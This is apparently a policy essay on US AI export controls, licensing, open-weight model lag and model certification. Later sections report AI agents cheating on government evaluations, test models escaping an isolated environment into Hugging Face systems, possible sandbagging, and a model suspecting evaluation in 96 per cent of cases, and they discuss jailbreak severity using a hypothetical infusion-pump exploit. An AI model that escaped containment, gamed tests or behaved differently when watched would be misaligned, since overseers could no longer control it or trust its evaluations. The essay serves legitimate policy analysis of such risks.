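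The Emirati deal is good evidence that a country will accept intrusive conditions to get technology it badly wants, but weaker evidence that it got permission because of its assurances. Logs and inspections make it harder to divert a chip, but an investment in an American data centre does not, and outsiders can't tell which counted for more. Danish hospitals would have no comparable investment to offer. If money or diplomatic favour can substitute for security, an applicant that has excellent security but lacks both could still be refused.

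Both examples concern chips, which inspectors can count. Judging what customers do with a model is harder, but its provider sees every request on its own servers and can cut off access in seconds. Once chips are abroad, data centre inspectors can't see every request or cut off access that quickly.

### Developers' programmes for cyber defenders

Developers have started vetting customers themselves. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, asks individual security professionals to verify their identity and lets companies apply for access for whole teams. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to selected organisations that defend important software. These programmes show that a provider can offer one model on different terms to different people, which the Danish case depends on.

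Glasswing also shows the limits of having a developer vet organisations alone. If the government had checked the South Korean telecommunications company before Anthropic gave it access, the government and Anthropic would at least have argued about the company's suspected ties to China earlier. A developer also has a commercial reason to be generous with access, because each organisation it admits may become a paying customer.

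The number of institutions is a problem for any joint list. When Commerce partly relaxed the June order, it exempted just over 100 American institutions by name, but the United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals. No export office could examine every hospital, bank and water company in every allied country. Accredited private bodies would have to do most of the vetting under a public standard and refer only doubtful cases to the export office. Combining licences with assurance therefore depends on the same certifiers that trusted infrastructure needs.

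### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains several parts of a combined system. Trump signed it ten days before the order to Anthropic. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model unusually helpful with biological weapons would not qualify on that ground.

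Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can then work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to these partners, though press accounts often describe the period as a wait before public release, as SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model.

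The rest of the order is mostly about defence. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Participating companies would use it to coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they found and decide which patches should go out first. The Department of Homeland Security also had to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators, but it has no rule for foreign hospitals.

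Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed either without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies a tension in the design, because a government benchmark for dangerous capability is the first thing a mandatory system would need.

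### What the administration has done since June

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Such help could matter a good deal to a hospital with two engineers and several hundred unpatched flaws.

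Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and kept it private. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several agencies would take part. The sources did not know who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

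*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it ruled out sharing models with other governments. With the rules unpublished and their scope unclear, the Danish authorities could hardly vouch for a hospital under them.

Meanwhile, a separate effort began to supply some assurance. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In December, the six companies agreed to dates for their commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce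 a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. For supporters of combining licences with assurance, the larger gap is that none of the five commitments ties an audit to access. The United States now has early versions of both assurance and permission, but a developer with an excellent audit isn't promised a faster review or permission to serve a hospital abroad.

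Critics from different political camps think the permission is already compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a de facto preapproval regime after OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the export order on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of a "green light" for GPT-5.6's broad launch on 8 July, and calls the export order a stark contradiction of section 3(c).

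That last charge goes further than the text supports. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use whatever export powers it had. The critics are more persuasive about the practical effect, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose a product overnight will probably treat a government request as an instruction, even under a voluntary framework.

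### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this informal pressure with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
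| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer must get approval | The model must meet government safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

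The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. In those 18 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold at the rate AISI estimated in February.

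The FRONTIER Act has become less of a compromise since the summer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the original bill in July with sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the MONITOR Act has none.

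Choosing between government and private testers involves a trade-off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, points out that a requirement to pass government review is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. Brundage and colleagues reach a different conclusion, partly because governments struggle to hire specialists.

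Government testers can also be under pressure from their own superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI staff were answering informally to a White House office. If the White House also decides which models to restrict, a developer may reasonably ask whether it decided before seeing the test results.

Hashim and colleagues describe no nationality test in any of the three proposals. Approval before release differs from both export control and certification because a model that fails is unavailable in the United States as well as abroad. It would have suited the worry about Fable 5's jailbreak better than an export order did, but it can't replace export control. A regulator that wanted to keep an approved model from a foreign military would still need a rule about customers, and approval alone would not stop Commerce from sending the developer an is-informed letter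 the next day.

A combined system could first have independent testers examine the model, then have the regulator decide whether anyone may have it, and finally require an export licence only for the abilities that remain dangerous in the wrong hands. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, includes the licensing step or gives an allied customer a way to qualify.

### Who writes the rules, and who benefits

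Companies that help write requirements may write ones they already meet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework before it was final, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

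Officials can't leave the developers out, because few other people know how safeguards fail in practice. In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups propose a better division of labour, in which the government sets binding standards and independent auditors check compliance whether or not the companies agree. Open consultation would also help. If the draft framework had been public, smaller developers and foreign customers could have objected to any clause that suited the three companies.

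Favouritism among companies is harder to rule out. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which could include restrictions on a model's output. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a White House that grants early access to only one political party. Unequal access among developers is a more immediate concern. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who say the government might be deciding who gets a head start.

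So far there are two public cases to compare. Anthropic, already in a dispute with the Pentagon, received a worldwide ban. OpenAI was asked to stagger its launch and received approval 12 days later. Officials may have favoured OpenAI, or OpenAI may have fared better because it had watched what happened to Anthropic and cooperated early. The Center for American Progress would keep the power to restrict a model but make it temporary, require disclosure and judicial review, and possibly let Congress override a restriction. A court could then examine the officials' reasons, which is the only reliable way to distinguish between the two explanations.

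Secret criteria do more damage when licences are combined with assurance than under pure export control. An official can forbid a sale without the buyer understanding the rule, but a hospital can't prepare evidence for a requirement it has never read. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers improve their own systems, but that risk doesn't justify hiding what a customer must do to protect its accounts. Allied governments are among those unsure what the criteria are, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

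Even a fair and public system could leave some people out permanently. A clinic in a poor country may have no accredited auditor nearby and no money to pay one. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for them. A hospital in a country that the US government distrusts may not qualify, however good its security is. The Diffusion Rule's tiers would have built differences like these into the supply of chips.

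Export controls are meant to exclude some users, so supporters of combining licences with assurance can't promise access to everyone. They can make exclusion depend less on wealth by paying for audits of small hospitals or letting a national health service apply for all its hospitals together. They can also make exclusion temporary by letting a licence requirement lapse when the restricted ability becomes widely available, much as BIS planned to do under the Diffusion Rule. A hospital that never qualifies would then have to wait until the requirement lapsed, and an attacker could still reach it before then.

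## Can a government keep a capable model from foreign users?

Export controls protect a hospital from foreign hackers only if the hackers can't get similar help another way. They can lie to a company that hosts a model, steal the weights, train their own model on an American model's answers, smuggle in chips, or download an open-weight model. A determined government can make most of these routes slower and more expensive. It has much less control over open-weight models, which in late 2026 were about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking.

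### Checking who uses a hosted model

A provider that must exclude foreigners needs to know each user's citizenship, which an email address and a payment card don't reveal. It would have to collect passports and check that they belong to the people using the model. Location is easier to check, because an internet address usually shows roughly where a connection comes from. But a user in Shanghai can cheaply route the connection through Dallas, and a location check wouldn't exclude a French citizen in Chicago.

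If the rule targets particular states, ownership matters more, so the provider would have to trace a corporate customer through its parent companies to whoever controls it. Some countries don't publish the names of company owners, and a front company can appoint a local resident as its director.

Business customers make this harder because people can use a model through another company's product without their own account, so the provider would have to rely on that company to check its staff and customers. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can regulate remote access under its current powers, it could claim authority over many dealings with foreigners that export controls have never covered.

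Someone who passes every check can still resell access. Providers can look for accounts that several people seem to be sharing, such as those that send requests at all hours in several languages, but a careful reseller will spread the work over many accounts. Money launderers still open bank accounts even though banks have had to identify their customers for decades.

Identity checks work better against people who need a lot of access than against those who need a little. A laboratory that wants to copy a model has to send an enormous number of requests, and patterns in those requests can reveal what it is doing, whereas a spy may need only one account for an afternoon.

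The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the American debate overrates chip controls and neglects cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Attention to these tools makes sense for hosted models, where the provider sees every request, but they stop being effective once a user can run the model without the provider.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

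A thief who gets a model's weights no longer needs the provider to use the model. A developer can't lock the weights away, because it must load them onto many machines to serve its customers, and every machine and administrator is a possible leak. It can encrypt the files, limit who may open them, vet its staff and restrict how fast data leaves its network. The size of the files also helps a little, because at 100 megabits per second, weights as large as Kimi K3's would take about five days to upload, which gives security staff some time to notice.

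A licence requirement doesn't prevent theft, so a government also has to require companies to secure model weights. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have done this for the most advanced closed weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in the top tier of countries could have stored those weights abroad, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains.

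It is unclear whether developers could keep out a capable state today. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had broken out of an environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue" and blame human failures such as poor isolation. The incident is weak evidence about the security of weights, which a developer may guard separately, but it shows that a leading developer had misjudged its defences. Models that can break into a hardened network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test, will also make weights easier to steal.

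A rival can use distillation to learn from a model without obtaining its weights. A laboratory that wants a better coding model can send an American model millions of programming problems, keep the answers that run correctly, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The American developer has already done the hardest part, getting a model to find good solutions at all. The laboratory learns more if it can also see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

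Experts disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites two sceptics. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and his doubt carries extra weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed it could. The researcher Nathan Lambert considers distillation's effect overstated and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

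A rival that copies a model by training on its outputs can also learn only from what the model will produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this method, called distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker than American models at writing exploits. A likely reason is that closed models usually refuse to write exploits, so a rival has few good examples to train on. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow down copying.

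Developers can make distillation harder, but any customer who can read a model's answers can also save them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which limits their ability to extract the model's reasoning.

### Smuggled chips

Chips are bulky enough for investigators to find. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a smuggling network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. The network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If all were H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about a year and a half to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights. One such network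 could help a Chinese laboratory a good deal, but it couldn't supply a frontier developer on its own.

A report by the House Select Committee on China concludes that the United States and its allies still control the most important chokepoints. It finds that China can't make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it wants, so it depends on foreign cloud computing (the target of the November 2026 chip rule). The committee also blames gaps in American policy and enforcement. Policy can also change quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how Washington reopened a route for licensed H200 sales to China in January 2026. Chinese buyers could then apply for a chip that had been smuggled a year earlier.

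Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models, because better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips. FDD (2025), which supports the controls, says they "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier AI. Both accept that chip controls slow Chinese developers, but neither shows that they keep a particular ability out of China for long.

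### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined a model from one of those developers. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests.

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, scored 24 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached full code execution, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

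The other test was the 32-step simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2.

A one-in-ten success rate can still be useful to a criminal, who can keep trying. If that rate held and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the rate comes from only ten attempts, too few to measure it precisely, and this network had no defenders to notice the failures. Repetition helps less with a task that a model never completes, so the zero out of 41 is better evidence of a real gap.

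The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without special access, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in scores. The network was also deliberately built with a route for attackers, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench.

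Other studies measure the gap in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability seems smaller. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January. These figures may be too low, because the LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. However, the essay also notes that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may lower the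 models' scores.

A December test is the most relevant to the June order, because it involved one of the two models that Commerce restricted. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer model with Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that had stronger security than earlier ones, and found the two models about equal. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so an open model took about five months to match Mythos 5 at this kind of attack.

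According to Maier (2026), Moonshot says it deliberately reduced *Kimi K3.1 Pro*'s ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. If that is true, a model can apparently be very good at attacking a network even when its makers have limited its ability to write exploits.

### What a delay is worth

A licence requirement on a closed model can hold back hostile users only until they get an equivalent that needs no licence. The longest it can delay them is therefore roughly the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. Theft and resale shorten the delay. The requirement could lengthen it if rivals depend on distillation, because they would have fewer of the closed model's answers to train on.

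The value of delaying attackers depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a group of hospitals has 120 serious software flaws that only a restricted model can find, and its engineers can use the model to find and patch 15 a month. If attackers get an equivalent model after *L* months and the hospitals wait *w* months for approval, the hospitals can patch 15 × (*L* − *w*) flaws before then, up to all 120.

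| Flaws patched in time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes 1 month | 30 | 75 | 120 |
| Approval takes 3 months | 0 | 45 | 120 |
| Access refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A slow licensing office still leaves the hospitals enough time to finish patching if the lag is 12 months, but it uses up the entire benefit if the lag is three months. At six months, which is close to the recent measurements for hacking, two extra months of paperwork leave 30 more flaws open. Hospitals without access gain nothing directly from a lag of any length, but they may benefit if their software suppliers have access and send them patches.

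A longer lag also means attackers have weaker tools at any given moment. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model three months behind the frontier can complete tasks about 64 per cent as long as a frontier model can, and a model 12 months behind can complete tasks about 17 per cent as long.

Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before the hospitals have installed it, a delay that the example leaves out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use a restricted model to find hundreds of flaws must also install the patches quickly, because attackers can use the published patches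 to find the same flaws.

This arithmetic supports short restrictions on models that are clearly ahead, provided that defenders get access immediately. The case for a permanent licence requirement is much weaker. If Commerce had kept its June order in place, the restriction on Mythos 5 would have lost much of its purpose by November, and hospitals abroad would have spent those five months without the model.

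### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

If open-weight models limit what export control can achieve, a government might try to restrict them too. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) describes how Kimi K3's release brought a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, Kratsios made his distillation accusation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations, would be "on the table". Listing Moonshot could make its next model harder to train, but anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep it.

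American developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because good free models undercut their prices. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI incident became an important argument against a ban. The company first tried to investigate the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the analysis required real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

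Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's case still shows that open weights can help a skilled defender in an emergency. A fast vetting programme for defenders might have met the same need, but Hugging Face couldn't wait for one.

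According to Zhou, the administration had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhou saw Washington moving towards technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American open-weight models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban.

### Which chokepoints remain after publication?

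Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that these controls can still work after developers publish the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chip controls can do far more to slow the training of the next open model than to stop people from running the current one. Uncompressed, at two bytes per number, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 70 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per number, it would need about 18. A criminal group could rent that many by the hour, and the November rule on rented chips doesn't apply until a data centre supplies the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies.

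A government could also restrict access through the companies that host open models. Few users own 18 H100s, so many will rely on a host, which can check identities and watch for attacks much as the developer of a closed model does. A government can regulate hosts in its own territory, but a blocked customer can look for a host abroad.

Controlling who can download an open-weight model looks less promising. Just Security objects that developers would have to verify everyone who wanted a copy, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. Download controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. American rules would bind American developers first, while the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

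Gomes objects more broadly that restriction may shift risk instead of reducing it. If people lose legal access and get no supervised alternative, some will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody audits their use. Gomes cites the chip-smuggling network and a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that their employees used prohibited AI tools. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* similarly warns that broad controls can make it harder to see where models end up.

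The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions fail overall. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later than legal ones, and office workers ignoring company policy is weak evidence of what a foreign army will do. Gomes's argument is most convincing for ordinary users in countries that can't train their own models, because they would lose a legal option and pose little danger. It is weakest for hostile intelligence services, which would avoid supervision anyway.

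Gomes would instead build safeguards into the hardware, using chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing. People could then share weights widely while regulators monitored the computers that run them. But the millions of chips already in use lack such features, so this would do little to control the models of 2026.

China's government may be able to extend the lag more than Washington can. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and he doubts it will tolerate public hacking tools for long. If Beijing stopped Moonshot and Z.AI from publishing their best weights, an American licence requirement would delay foreign users for longer than it does now, but the extra delay would depend on a decision Washington doesn't control.

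## Can tests and audits show that a model deserves trust?

Licensing a closed model may now delay foreign attackers by only about half a year, which makes certifying models more attractive. But a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. It could state that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards resist misuse, or that it behaves as intended when unobserved. Testers are good at finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but much worse at showing that an ability is absent, and they have no settled way to predict how a model will behave unobserved.

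### What a model can do

Success on a test is strong evidence of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, so it can clearly attack networks. Failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given the model poor tools, too little time or an unclear task.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, had a related problem with Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic before saying so with more confidence. METR published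 this on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model.

Test scores can also be too high. When CAISI searched records of its past evaluations, it found AI agents that had cheated. Some had solved a task using information they wouldn't have had in the situation the test imitated. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, cautions that the search may have missed other cases.

A model could also deliberately underperform on tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done so. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in the results. METR therefore needed to be able to read the model's reasoning and to get candid answers from OpenAI, in addition to the test scores.

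Capability tests are therefore better at justifying a restriction than at justifying approving a model for everyone, which makes them more useful to a licensing office than to a certifier.

### Where to draw the line

Either office must decide which models need the closest examination. The simplest measure is training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model. The abandoned Diffusion Rule relied on it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But better algorithms and distillation can produce the same abilities with less computing. Training compute also can't be used to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards.

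Tested capability is closer to what officials worry about, but the measurements are often too uncertain to support a sharp line. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said the acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

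Another possible measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the *n* words that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the model's perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For two words with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

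Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to compute and gives a single number, but it can't separate skill at hacking from skill at history. It can also miss the effects of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous.

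It would make more sense to use compute to choose which models to test early, and then decide who may use a model based on the abilities found in testing.

### How well safeguards resist misuse

It is easier to test a model's safeguards than to show that it lacks an ability, because testers can attack safeguards and record how long it takes to bypass them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system tested in some way. But the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Measuring that time is more useful to a buyer than a simple pass, since Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

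A perfect test result still leaves some risk. If a certifier tries 3,000 attack prompts and none works, the true success rate could still be about one in 1,000, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100,000 similar prompts might succeed about 100 times. Real attackers also try methods that the certifier never thought of.

Developers and officials therefore need to agree on how serious a particular jailbreak is, which they could not do in June. That month, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a severity scale that would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

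Imagine a security researcher gets a hosted model to write working attack code for one brand of hospital infusion pump. Her method takes a long, carefully worded conversation and works about once in 40 attempts. She tells only the developer, but a month later someone else finds the method and posts a program that automates it.

| Criterion | What it measures | Score when she reports it | Score a month later |
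|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | High: no weaker model can write the code | High |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works for | Low: one brand of pump | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little human effort an attack needs | Low: skilled prompting and many retries | High: the program does the work |
| Discoverability | How easily others can get the technique | Low: only she and the developer know it | High: anyone can download it |

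The jailbreak now has three high scores instead of one, although the model hasn't changed. A certifier would have to update its judgement the same day. Scores can also fall. The capability gain score would drop to low if an open-weight model became able to write the same code.

Anthropic's proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. With a simple average, the jailbreak would look fairly minor at first, even though an attack on infusion pumps could kill patients. None of the criteria directly measures the harm an attack would do, although Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks.

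The scale would have given the two sides in June a common vocabulary, but they would still have disagreed about how much capability Amazon's bypass added.

On 30 June, Anthropic called the scale a work in progress and promised more details soon. No finished version appears to have come out by early December, and no government or certifier appears to have adopted the draft.

Even excellent safeguards give no protection when they are off, and tests of the public product can miss this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Testing the public product would not have revealed the lapse, because the filters were off in the company's exchanges with contractors. An auditor would have needed to examine how Anthropic used its models internally.

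### Whether a model behaves as intended when unobserved

The hardest claim to certify is that a model has no harmful tendencies its developer has missed. Researchers call such tendencies misalignment. In the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

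The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

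A certificate based on limited capabilities would lose its basis as models improved. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, but its successor may be able to cause one. Evaluators would have to show that each new model was still too weak, and METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5.

Good behaviour on tests is weak evidence if a model acts differently outside them. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The same problem can arise in an AI model without anyone programming it to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This makes the model's good behaviour less reassuring,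 though it doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere.

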